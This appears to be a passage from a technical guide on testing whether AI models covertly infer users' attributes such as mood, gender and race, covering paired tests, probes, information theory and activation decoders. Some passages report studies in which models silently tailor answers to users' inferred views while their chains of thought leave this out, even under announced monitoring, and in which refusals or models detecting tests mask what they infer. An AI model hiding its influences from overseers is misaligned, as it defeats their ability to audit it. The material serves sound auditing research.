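Measuring a revealed belief, which shows in answers that depend on the attribute, takes more care than asking outright. Choi and colleagues take a conversation and add a follow-up question, such as what to wear to a friend's wedding. They sample several answers. A second model, the judge, reads each answer and says which value of the attribute it assumed, with "none of the above" among the options. Judges can favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers put the same question to the judge repeatedly with the options shuffled. The average is the revealed belief:

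$$p(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_{ij}(a)$$

Here $p_{ij}(a)$ is the probability the judge assigns to value $a$ for answer $i$ under shuffle $j$. They used two answers and up to ten shuffles for their largest dataset.

The result means little without a baseline, because models have default assumptions. The models that Choi and colleagues studied tend to assume the United States if nothing in the conversation suggests a country. The researchers therefore ask the same question without the cue as a baseline. They keep a case only if the value that the cue points to is the most probable with the cue, and its probability exceeds the baseline by more than 0.01.

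That rule suits their purpose of collecting clean training examples. A tester looking for covert inference should look at the shift in probabilities. In an invented example, a model asked about renewing a driver's licence gives the United States a probability of 0.85 and Japan 0.02. After the user mentions a Tokyo railway station, the figures become 0.55 and 0.40. The rule would discard this case because the United States is still ahead. But the cue has made Japan twenty times as probable, so the model has plainly inferred something.

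The follow-up question can also bias the answer. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 models to write a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman. Comparing with a baseline doesn't fix this, because if the answer is "female" nearly every time, a cue that the user is a woman can barely increase the share of "female" answers.

This problem is serious for real conversations, where cues are faint. Choi and colleagues found only two follow-up questions that worked on such conversations, one asking for a Wikipedia-style infobox about the user and the other for an obituary. Both worked only for gender in the 8-billion-parameter model, and were too biased to use for the other attributes tested or in the 70-billion-parameter model. The measured beliefs are still useful as a standard, and the researchers trained decoders to predict them from activations.

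Holmov and colleagues ask the model a multiple-choice question about the user, because it can hedge or refuse in an open answer. They rotate the options and read off the probability of each option letter, which gives a number even when the model would have refused in prose. But this method still asks the model outright, so, as with other direct questions, the question itself may prompt the inference.

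Testers also need a rule for what counts as evidence. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) suggests a good one, which is to count only values that the request left open and to list the possible values before looking at any output. If a user asks for restaurants without mentioning diet and the model recommends vegetarian ones, it may hold information that the user is vegetarian. If the user asked for vegetarian restaurants, the same recommendations are not evidence. Testers also should not conclude anything about the user's ethics or health from the recommendations.

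For the voice model, a suitable question might be "Should this employee take the next call now or in ten minutes?" The developer would also ask it after a calm recording, since the question itself hints that something went wrong. The question must not state the employee's mood, as "How should a manager speak to her after that outburst?" does.

### Paired tests

Most of these follow-up questions would never come up in the product's actual use. A paired test can use the product's real task instead. The tester prepares two inputs that differ in only one cue, runs the product on both and compares the outputs.

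Suppose the developer writes 1,000 scripts for an employee's half of a call, and actors voice each one twice, once calmly and once angrily. The customer's half is the same in both versions. The model writes a coaching note for every recording, and the developer counts the notes that include a "stay calm" tip. The tip appears in the notes for 62 of the angry versions and 41 of the calm ones. The numbers in this example are invented.

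| | Tip in the calm version | No tip in the calm version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip in the angry version | 27 | 35 | 62 |
| No tip in the angry version | 14 | 924 | 938 |
| Total | 41 | 959 | 1,000 |

In 951 pairs the two notes agree, so those pairs do not favour either tone. The evidence comes from the 49 pairs that disagree. If tone made no difference, each of these would be as likely to fall one way as the other, like a coin toss. On average 24.5 of the 49 would have the tip only in the angry version, with a standard deviation of 3.5. The actual number is 35, which is three standard deviations higher. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses the square of that distance:

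$$\chi^2 = \frac{(35-14)^2}{35+14} = \frac{441}{49} = 9.0$$

If tone had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in a thousand (p ≈ 0.003). Pairing makes the test more sensitive by accounting for scripts that prompt the tip however the actor reads them. A standard comparison of 62 with 41, which treats the recordings as if they came from unrelated calls, gives a p-value of about 0.03.

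The effect is small. An angry voice raises the chance of the tip by 2.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 3.5. But the developer claimed that an employee's emotional tone makes no difference to any note, and this result is strong evidence against that claim.

Before accepting that, the developer should run the calm recordings twice to see how often two notes on the same audio differ. The model chooses its words partly at random, which may account for many of the 49 disagreements. The developer should also use many actors, since otherwise the result might apply only to one man's angry voice. Finally, the developer should choose the tip in advance, because someone who searched 20 independent tips for the largest difference would find one with a p-value this low about 5% of the time by chance.

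A harder problem is that an angry voice is usually also louder and faster. The pair differs in all three, so the model may be reacting to volume or pace rather than anger. A third version that is loud and fast but cheerful would help show which. If the cheerful recordings get the tip as often as the angry ones, the model is probably responding to volume or pace. This difference could matter legally, because detecting a raised voice is not in itself inferring an emotion.

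With text, replacing one cue with another, such as "mum" with "dad", is safer than trying to delete it, because it leaves much less to the tester's judgement. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short texts and asked which personal attributes a language model could infer from them. The participants did only slightly better than chance. When they rewrote the texts to block a particular inference, they succeeded 28% of the time. Paraphrasing was their most common strategy and the least effective. A tester who paraphrases a message to make it "neutral" may therefore leave the cue in both versions, and so find no difference in how the model responds.

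### What a refusal shows

Suppose the developer asks the voice model whether an employee sounded angry, and it replies that it cannot determine a speaker's emotions. That reply is poor evidence that the model cannot infer them, because developers can train or instruct a model to give it without changing what the model can infer.

In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) deliberately induced refusals to protect people who post online from being profiled with a language model. Their method rewrites the most revealing words in a post and adds a short string to the end. A random search finds a string that makes the model likely to start its reply with "I" and continue with a refusal, such as "I cannot answer that". Together, the two steps cut open models' accuracy at inferring personal attributes from about 50% to below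 5%.

The added string removes none of the person's words, so the model still receives any remaining clues but outputs something else. The researchers also built a version for models that do not refuse, which steers the guess to a wrong value, such as "male" for a woman. A wrong answer therefore may not mean the model is unable to infer the attribute.

How often models refuse also varies by attribute, and this has little to do with how hard the attribute is to infer. In a test on voices, *HearSay Benchmark* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 61% of questions about a speaker's income but under 2% of questions about gender. In Seki's study, the slower "Thinking" version of GPT-5.2 answered "Not applicable" when asked to infer gender for 6 of the 15 users, but it never declined to infer anyone's personality or values. When it did infer a gender, users rated over 75% of its answers a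 5 or a 6.

A refusal also does not show that the model makes no use of the attribute. A voice model could decline every question about emotion and still produce the 35 and 14 pairs in the example, because writing a coaching note does not involve answering a question about mood. Refusals do support the narrower claim that a manager cannot get a list of angry employees simply by asking for one, which is worth testing with many phrasings. Safety filters blocked few requests of this kind in 2023. Staab and colleagues found that models refused between 0% and 10.7% of their requests, and many of the refusals at the top of that range seemed to be reactions to upsetting topics in the comments.

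### Reasoning that leaves the attribute out

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A developer could search this text for mentions of mood or religion, but it is not guaranteed to include everything that influenced the answer. The chain of thought is itself an output, which the model produces from the same activations as the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap in 15 open models. Its prompts ask for a view on a contested matter, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Of these prompts, 5,000 include a cue about the user's preferences, such as whether they are liberal or conservative, and 100 have no cue. The cue is either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model has to infer the preference.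 It appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool, as when an assistant looks up someone's files. The researchers counted only cases where the model took a firm position with the cue but not without it.

They call the share of answers that match the user's preference the cue-following rate, CFR. Among the matching answers, the verbalized commitment rate, VCR, is the share in which the reasoning says that the model is tailoring its answer. The share of all answers that match the preference silently is then

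$$UAR = CFR \times (1 - VCR)$$

In a hypothetical example, if half of the answers match and the reasoning mentions the tailoring in 40% of those, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) match without the reasoning mentioning it.

In all 15 models, the reasoning was less likely to mention tailoring when the model had to infer the preference than when the cue stated it, and less likely when the cue came through a tool than when it was in the user's message. The second difference ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers showed 11 of the models the same material and asked which side it pointed to, each got over 80% right, so the models had not simply missed the cues. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help, and changed the gap between the user's message and a tool by at most 0.07.

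This study gives better evidence that models don't admit to tailoring their answers than that the cue caused the answers to match the preference. Across the conditions, between 43% and 58% of answers matched, but each question has two sides, so a model that ignored the cue would also match some of the time. The exact rates also depend on the judge model, since a second judge found more admissions of tailoring in all 15 models, though the main pattern held.

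This pattern makes covert inference hard to detect by reading the model's reasoning, because inferred attributes are the kind that appear least often in it. Suppose the call-centre product fetched an employee's past emails through a tool, and the voice model inferred her politics from them. A chain of thought that didn't mention her politics would be weak evidence that they had not affected the note. A mention would be more useful, because it would give the developer something specific to check with a paired test.

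### The strengths and limits of black-box tests

A paired test has the advantage of measuring what happens to people. If an employee gets more "stay calm" tips because her voice sounds angry, and her manager reads them before an appraisal, the harm is the same however the model stores information. The test's validity therefore doesn't depend on any theory of how neural networks work. The test also works when the developer won't share the model's activations, and the developer can repeat it on each new version with the same recordings.

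The test covers only the differences somebody thought to count. The developer in the example counted one tip. The model might also praise angry employees less warmly or write them shorter notes, and a count of tips would miss both. Some models can detect that they are being tested, and a model may have abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out.

If the test finds no difference, the model may carry no information about the employee's mood, or it may carry plenty that did not affect these particular notes. In the second case, a new feature or a slightly different prompt could later cause an effect. Outputs alone cannot distinguish the two cases, so the developer has to look at the activations.

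## Training probes to read attributes from activations

The simplest way to look for an attribute inside a model is to train a probe. The developer of the voice model would collect recordings of employees known to have been angry or calm, run the model on them, save the activations, and fit a small classifier that predicts mood from those activations. This is easy to do, but deciding what the classifier's score means is much harder, and most disputes about probing are about that.

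### The procedure

The developer first needs recordings labeled by emotion, and each way of getting the labels has a drawback. Actors can read the same script calmly and angrily, which makes the labels certain, but acted anger may not sound like real anger. Employees can report how they felt, but they may not remember or admit it. Listeners can rate the recordings, but the probe then learns what those listeners consider angry.

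Next, the developer chooses which activations to save, since a single call to the model produces a list of them for every token at every layer. A common choice is the last token before the answer begins, because attention can bring information there from the whole input. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) recorded activations at that token, from every fourth layer. The developer can also average the activations over all the tokens.

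The developer then fits the probe, which is usually a logistic classifier:

$$p(\text{angry} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ holds one weight for each entry, and $b$ is a constant. The probe multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results and $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. A sum of 0 gives 50%, and a sum of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The weights also define a direction in the space of activations. Researchers can later push the activations along this direction, or remove it from them, to see what changes.

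*From Behavior to Mechanism* used 8,192 numbers per example and only 100 examples, and a probe of that size will fit its training data perfectly whether or not there is any signal. The probe should therefore be judged only by its score on new data, which should come from different people. If the same employees appear in the training and test recordings, the probe may learn to recognise the voice of one man who is usually angry. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) trained probes for users' demographics and kept all of a participant's conversations on the same side of the split. Topic can mislead a probe in the same way, since calls about refunds may be angrier than calls about passwords. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained each probe on seven types of scenario and tested it on an eighth.

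If researchers try every layer and report the best of forty scores, that score is partly luck. *Why2Speak* (2026) therefore chose its layers using the training data alone.

Finally, the developer compares the probe with simpler classifiers that do not use the model's processing. *Represented but misread* (2026) has a good set of four. One counts short sequences of characters, one counts words and word pairs, and one uses 14 surface statistics such as text length and punctuation. The fourth is a probe on the input embeddings, the numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer processes them.

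### Gender, race and class from indirect cues

In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) trained probes on four open models: Magistral 24B from France, Qwen3 14B from China, and GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo2-1B from the United States. They wrote 2,500 synthetic dialogues in which a user states their gender, race and class. Each attribute had only two values: male or female, Black or White, rich or poor. The dialogues also mentioned others, such as a rich neighbour of a poor user, so that the probes would learn to distinguish the user's attributes from other people's. Another 500 prompts disclosed none of these attributes. A quarter of all prompts were in languages other than English.

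Bouchaud and Ramaciotti fitted a separate probe for each attribute at each layer, using the activations at the last token. They report the AUC, which for the gender probe is the chance that a randomly chosen woman gets a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. At the best layer, the AUC was 0.995 for Magistral, 0.999 for Qwen3, 0.990 for GPT-OSS and 0.921 for the much smaller OLMo. The best layer was 20 of 40 in Magistral and 33 of 40 in Qwen3.

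These scores are unremarkable because the user has just told the model the attribute that the probe has to predict. The researchers then ran a more interesting test, applying the same probes without retraining to prompts that contained only an indirect cue.

The probe for Magistral had an AUC of 0.989 for gender, using common American first names, and 0.984 for race, using surnames common among Black or White Americans. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also compared the probe's gender score for each of 50 occupations with the real share of women in it. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.87 for Qwen3, 0.82 for GPT-OSS and 0.79 for Magistral. Class scores correlated less strongly with hourly wages, at 0.70 for GPT-OSS and about 0.4 for the other two. They also tested foods, sports, clothes and other items that 398 Americans had ranked in an earlier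 survey. For GPT-OSS, the probe's rankings matched the survey's on about 80% of pairs for gender and race, and 68% for class.

The probes' training data contained no names and no lists of jobs, so the probes can't have learned from it that most nurses are women. That association must come from the model. It may be shallow, though, because older word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers, contain similar stereotypes, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note. A probe on the input embeddings would show how much the model's layers add. The stereotypes probably come from the model's training text. OLMo's training data is public, and the gender that OLMo associated with an occupation closely followed the share of women among people described in that data as doing the job (a correlation of 0.80).

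Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then tested whether such cues affect the model's advice. They put a user's sport into the system prompt, as if the chatbot had remembered it from an earlier conversation, and asked which of two jobs, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female, would suit the user. GPT-5 recommended the male job in 82.7% of cases after a sport associated with men, and in 62.5% after one associated with women. They also describe their measure as the share of stereotypical recommendations, so the 62.5% may instead be the share of female jobs recommended after a women's sport, which would make the effect larger. On either reading, GPT-5's advice changed with the sport, even though it refused over 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman".

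This is weaker evidence of gender inference than it looks, because a boxer and a dancer may suit different jobs for reasons unrelated to gender, and outsiders can't run a probe on GPT-5 to check. A smaller experiment, which used only ten first names, gives clearer evidence because a name is linked to a sport only through the kind of person who tends to have that name. GPT-OSS suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often to users with female-sounding names, and jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting more than twice as often to users with male-sounding names.

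### Real people

Synthetic users reveal their attributes more clearly than real users do, so probes trained on synthetic users may not work on real ones. The evidence on whether such probes transfer is mixed.

In their 2025 poster *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues also started with synthetic data. They had ChatGPT and Llama play users of different ages, genders, education levels and economic status, and trained probes on the resulting conversations. They then applied the gender probe, without further training, to comments by real Reddit users who had stated their gender. It was right 89.5% of the time, but the poster does not give the proportion of men among those users. If 80% were men, a probe that always answered "male" would be right 80% of the time. The poster also gives no score for a classifier that uses only the words in the comments.

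Neplenbroek and colleagues got much lower scores. They used two collections of real chatbot conversations, 8,011 in one and 26,521 in the other, whose participants had reported their own demographics. Probes on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B generally beat guessing by a small margin in some of the later layers. On the larger collection, the probes on Gemma mostly scored below 0.3 on macro F1. This measure runs from 0 to 1, falls when a probe misses members of a group or wrongly assigns people to it, and gives small groups the same weight as large ones. Asking a model directly for the attributes worked little better. On the smaller collection, the much larger Kimi K2.6 beat always guessing the largest group for only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency.

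The two results use different measures, and the low F1 scores are for attributes with several possible values, which are harder to guess by chance. But most of the gap probably comes from the data. Reddit users often write about their own lives, while someone who asks a chatbot for cafes in Pondicherry reveals little. A developer who probes only synthetic dialogues will therefore tend to overestimate what a model infers in ordinary use, but probing only short real conversations may underestimate what the model could infer about a user whose history it remembers.

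### What a high score can mean

A probe can score well because the attribute is obvious from the text, regardless of what the model does with that attribute. *Hidden Signals in Language* (Agarwalla and Sayer, 2026) shows that simple methods can predict personal attributes from text. Agarwalla and Sayer used a small embedding model to convert more than a million Reddit comments into lists of numbers, then trained logistic classifiers and decision trees on them. These predicted gender, country, age group and personality type better than always guessing the most common value. The average improvement in macro F1 was 0.25 for gender and between 0.20 and 0.23 for the four personality traits. These averages somewhat overstate the method's performance, because Agarwalla and Sayer first searched for promising combinations of forum and trait.

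They conclude that larger language models can probably make the same inferences, which is reasonable. But their result also makes it harder to show that a particular model has made them. If a simple classifier can find gender in the text, then a probe that finds gender in a large model's activations may only show that the activations retain information from the text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared the results of four influential probing studies, including one on user demographics, with what the input text alone predicts. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

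Another possibility is that the probe has learned the task itself. A large enough probe can memorise which patterns go with which labels, even if the model has not organised its activations by the attribute at all. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a test for this. They were studying probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a part of speech at random, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. Nothing in English predicts these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then defined

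$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe, which only computes weighted sums, scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on randomly assigned ones, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Because the larger probe could memorise random labels almost as well as it learned real ones, its high score is much weaker evidence that ELMo's activations encode parts of speech.

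The remaining possibility is that the model has computed the attribute, meaning that its layers have turned scattered clues in the prompt into something a simple probe can use. *Why2Speak* gives an example, although it concerns a model's decision and not a user attribute. Before the model reasoned about whether to intervene, probes predicted its decision only slightly better than a classifier on the prompt text did. After the reasoning, the probes did much better.

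### The call-centre probe

Suppose the developer trains a linear probe for anger on the voice model and tests it on 1,000 recordings of employees and topics that were not in the probe's training data. Half the employees are angry. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Classifier | What it uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Nothing | 50% |
| Control probe | Activations, with random labels | 55% |
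| Transcript classifier | The words of the call | 71% |
| Probe | Activations | 78% |

Because anger is a property of a whole call, not of a word, the random labels in the control task have to follow something that recurs across calls. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as random labels on the inputs. If the developer shuffled the labels call by call, even a huge probe would score about 50% on new calls, so the control would reveal errors in the procedure but not memorisation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses labels that cover a whole state of the model, and its control labels follow that state's position in a chain of reasoning, which a probe could otherwise exploit. For the call centre, the developer could list the forty greetings that employees use and label each one "angry" or "calm" at random. The control probe would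 then have to identify the greeting and remember its label.

The probe scores 78% on the real task and 55% on the control task, so its selectivity is 23 points. It has little capacity to memorise, and most of its success reflects how the model's activations are organised.

The transcript classifier is a tougher comparison because it scores 71% from the words alone. The probe's lead over it is 7 points, or 70 calls in 1,000, which only the activations account for. Suppose only the probe is right on 130 calls and only the transcript classifier is right on 60. McNemar's test gives $\chi^2 = (130-60)^2/190 \approx 26$, so chance is a very unlikely explanation, although calls by the same employee are not fully independent.

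Those 7 points may come from tone of voice, or the model may understand words better than the transcript classifier does. A classifier that counts words will miss the sarcasm in "oh good, another update". The difference matters legally because the European Commission reads the emotion ban as covering tone but not wording. To check, the developer can give the same model the written transcript and train a second probe on the resulting activations. A score of 77% would mean that the sound adds almost nothing, while 71% would mean that the 7 points probably come from the voice.

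Subtracting 71 from 78 can also understate what the activations add. The activations may preserve the tone of the call but lose some of the wording, so the two classifiers may be right about different calls. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) instead trains one probe on the baseline and the activations together, then subtracts the score of a probe trained on the baseline alone. If the combined probe scored 82%, the activations would add 11 points to the transcript's score, rather than 7.

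Even those 11 points don't prove that the model computed anger, because its layers may only have preserved the loudness of the voice. To check, the developer should run the same probe on the sound representation that enters the first layer and see whether it predicts anger equally well there.

### Why a low score does not show absence

Now suppose the probe had scored 51%. The model could still encode mood well, because a probe can score this low for many other reasons.

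A probe may miss an attribute that can be read from activations at other tokens. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that summarises hospital notes so that its activations at the last token of the prompt would not reveal the patient's recorded race. The accuracy of probes on that token fell towards 20%, which is chance with five groups. Race was still much easier to predict from the average of the activations over all the prompt's tokens, so an auditor who checked only the last token would have passed the model.

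The information may also be in a form that a linear probe can't use. Suppose two entries of the activations are each either 1 or −1, and the employee is angry whenever they match. A linear probe adds up weighted entries. Its sums for the two angry combinations, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), have the same total as its sums for the two calm ones, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so no choice of weights makes both angry sums positive and both calm sums negative. If the four cases are equally common, the best logistic probe gives every call a probability of 50%. A probe that can multiply the two entries gets every call right. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tried a nonlinear probe on OLMo for their user attributes and found no significant improvement, but that result may not hold for other attributes or models.

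Poor labels also lower the score. If the listeners mislabeled a random fifth of the calls, a probe that is right 90% of the time will agree with their labels only 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). Systematic mistakes are worse. For example, a probe trained on actors who shout when angry may miss the anger of a real employee who goes quiet.

A probe's score can fall because the recordings contain less information, as on a bad phone line. Garg compares the score with a floor, which is what simple inputs predict, and a ceiling, which is the most that anyone could predict from the full input. In an experiment on small models that pool the results of several studies, a change in the data reduced the share of variation that a probe explained from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe still recovered about four fifths of the gap between floor and ceiling. Without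 that comparison, the lower score could be mistaken for a sign that the model had got worse at representing the quantity.

A probe's score can depend more on the wording of its training examples than on the model. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes for whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. Researchers build these by comparing activations on prompts that announce a test with activations on ordinary prompts. Noël wrote six versions of each kind and tried all 36 combinations on four sizes of the same model. Larger models scored higher with some wordings and lower with others. The correlation between score and size ranged from −0.82 to 0.94, and both extremes used the same announcement of a test. Only 0.8% of the variation in scores came from differences between the models. These probes subtract one average from another instead of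 fitting weights, so the figures may not apply to a logistic probe. Still, if a new version of the voice model scores lower than the old one, the developer needs to compare them on several sets of scripts before concluding that the new one encodes less anger.

### The theoretical limit

A developer could fix all of these problems by searching every layer with large probes and excellent labels. But for models that process text, the claim that the activations contain no information about an attribute would still nearly always be false.

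Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that the standard kind of language model is almost certainly injective, meaning that it gives different activations for any two different prompts. Their proof treats the distance between two prompts' last-token activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is so smooth that it is zero either for every setting of the weights or only on an infinitely thin set of them, like a curve on a sheet of paper. They rule out the first case by constructing a setting that gives the two prompts different activations. Training starts from random weights, which land on the thin set with probability zero, and they show that ordinary training steps do not move the weights onto it.

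Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for counterexamples, but among 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs, they found no two with the same last-token activations in any model they tested. They then wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the activations at every position of one layer. It works from left to right, trying tokens at each position until the activations match. For 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the activations of GPT-2, a small model, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. They conclude that companies should give stored activations the same legal protection as the user's text.

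Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, had already worked out what follows from this property, which they assumed without proof. Write $S$ for the sentence, $h(S)$ for its activations and $T$ for the attribute. Then

$$I(T; h(S)) = I(T; S)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the standard measure of how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The activations contain exactly as much information about the attribute as the text does. If a transcript shows that an employee is furious, then so do the activations of any model the theorem covers. This is true even of a model with random weights that nobody has trained, and which has plainly inferred nothing.

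The theorem covers only text, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave extending it to other inputs, such as music and images, as an open problem. A voice model might lose some of the speaker's tone when it first converts sound into numbers. A developer could also break the property on purpose, for example by giving "mum" and "dad" identical embeddings, but the rest of the message might still reveal which parent was writing.

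### Information that someone can use

Mutual information is unhelpful here because it ignores how hard the information is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with an encrypted message. The message contains the enemy's plans in principle, because unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is useless to anyone without the key.

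They therefore measure information relative to a class of readers, written $V$, which is the set of prediction methods that someone is able to use. The class might contain all linear probes, or all neural networks up to a certain size. The uncertainty that remains after reading the activations is the lowest average penalty that any method $f$ in the class can achieve, where the penalty is large if the method gave the true label a low probability:

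$$H_V(Y \mid h) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[h](Y)\right]$$

The usable information is the amount by which the activations reduce that uncertainty:

$$I_V(h \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid h)$$

If $V$ includes every possible method, this equals ordinary mutual information. In the call-centre example, half the employees are angry, so the uncertainty before reading anything is 1 bit. Suppose the linear probe is 78% confident in each answer and right 78% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is 0.76 bits, so a linear probe can extract about 0.24 bits of information about anger from the activations. The same calculation gives about 0.13 bits for the transcript classifier.

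Unlike mutual information, usable information about an attribute can increase as a model processes its input, just as decryption makes a message readable. For a given class of probes, a model has computed an attribute if its layers have increased the usable information about it.

The definition also means that a claim that an attribute is absent holds only for a particular class of probes. Xu and colleagues tested this on three datasets by training representations to hide a sensitive attribute from one type of neural network. This worked against that type, but other types could usually extract more information about the attribute.

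The choice of probe class therefore depends on the claim. A regulator who wants to show that the voice model has worked out employees' moods should use the simple, selective probes that Hewitt and Liang prefer, because a large probe might work out the moods itself. A developer who wants to show that mood is absent should follow Pimentel and colleagues, who argue for the most accurate probe available, however complex, and see nothing wrong with memorisation. A weak probe's failure to detect mood would prove little. The developer could then report, for example, that no network with up to two hidden layers, trained on 20,000 labelled calls, predicted anger better than chance from any of the voice model's layers.

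The probes' power needs an upper limit, or the test becomes impossible to pass. A powerful enough probe could reconstruct the words of the call from the activations and judge the employee's mood from those, so it would find anger in any model that had kept the words. The lower limit is easier to set. The probes should be capable of at least the kinds of computation that the model's own later layers perform, because the results of those layers end up in the coaching note. Those layers start with weighted sums, as a linear probe does, but then apply nonlinear steps, so a test that uses only linear probes is too weak.

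## Using a second model to describe activations in words

A probe detects only the attribute it was trained to detect. The developer of the voice model could train probes for anger, religion and race and still not know whether the model infers that an employee belongs to a trade union. But a claim that the model makes no prohibited inference covers every prohibited attribute, including those without a probe. A decoder partly addresses this problem. It is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, or to answer questions about them.

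### Answering questions about activations

The earliest decoders were copies of the model being studied, with no extra training. Researchers put the model's activations into the copy and asked it about them. The results were unreliable, because activations from the middle layers look very different from the embeddings a model normally receives as input. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) trained the copy for the task.

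Each of their training examples begins with an instruction and a question, such as "Be a pirate. What color is the sky?" The model replies like a pirate, and another language model writes a question and answer about that behaviour, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". The researchers insert the first model's saved activations into the decoder's prompt in place of dummy tokens, add the question about the behaviour, and train the decoder to give the answer. If the saved activations covered the words "Be a pirate", the decoder could copy the instruction. For part of the data, the researchers therefore use only the activations over the question about the sky, which contain some information about the instruction because of attention.

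After training on 16,732 such examples, the decoder could answer new kinds of questions. In one test, the researchers told a model to pretend to be one of 25 scientists and gave it ordinary requests. The decoder received only the activations over the user's words, but it identified the scientist with accuracy 18.7 percentage points higher than GPT-4, which was given the whole conversation. Barez and colleagues still list generalisation as a weakness of the method, so a developer can't assume that a decoder trained on examples about pirates and scientists will also work for questions about a caller's religion.

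### Transluce's study of user models

Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce trained LatentQA decoders specifically to describe what a model assumes about its user. They listed 80 attributes, each with 3 to 20 possible values. For each value, they generated system prompts that reveal it and user questions whose answers depend on it. In one example, the system prompt says that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day. They kept only cases in which the model's answer reflected the attribute, which left 78,964 examples for Llama 3.1 8B and 109,514 for the 70B version. The decoder received activations only from the user's question, so it could not copy the attribute from the system prompt.

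They trained a decoder on 74 attributes and held out gender, age group, religious affiliation, region, employment status and marital status to test whether it could read attributes it wasn't trained to read. On most test sets, a decoder trained without these attributes did at least as well as asking the model about the attribute directly. It did worse on a set of stereotyped self-descriptions when the question was about country, occupation or religion.

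Choi and colleagues judged their decoders by two criteria. Under the reading criterion, the decoder's answer should match the belief revealed by the model's own answers. Under the control criterion, editing the activations until the decoder gives a different answer should change the model's behaviour to match.

The hardest test of reading used PRISM, a collection of real chatbot conversations whose participants had reported their demographics. The decoder for the 8B model gave the participant's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the model was asked directly. The decoder's answer matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time.

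An accuracy of 61% is modest for an attribute that usually has one of two values. The 73% is more interesting, because the decoder is meant to describe the model's assumptions, including the wrong ones. A linear probe trained on the participants' actual gender predicted the model's belief less accurately than the decoder did. Similarly, if the call-centre developer trained a probe on how employees really felt, it could fail to detect that a model regularly misclassifies one group's calm voices as angry.

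However, the decoder began as a copy of the model it was reading, so it presumably has the same stereotypes. If it recovered the user's words from the activations and made its own guess, that guess would also tend to match the model's belief.

On the 70B model, the decoder identified the participant's gender only 47% of the time. Asking the model directly was much less accurate, at 26% for an open question and 6% for multiple choice. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable.

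### Why steering needed more layers than reading

To test whether the decoder could be used to control the model, the researchers started with a prompt that led the model to assume, for example, that a person was a woman. They adjusted the activations in 20 small steps, each chosen to make the decoder more likely to answer "male". Then they let the model continue from the edited activations and checked which gender it assumed.

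In a comparison of a decoder that read one middle layer with one that read every layer, neither was clearly better at reading activations. Edits made through the one-layer decoder changed the decoder's answer but had much less effect on the model's behaviour, while edits through the all-layer decoder usually changed both.

The most likely explanation is that a model holds the same information in many layers, and reading it requires only one copy. But when the model writes its answer, attention draws on the user's message at every layer, including those below the edit, where the original cue is intact. Pan and colleagues steered a model with a one-layer decoder, but they used it to change the model's weights, which can affect many layers at once, instead of its activations.

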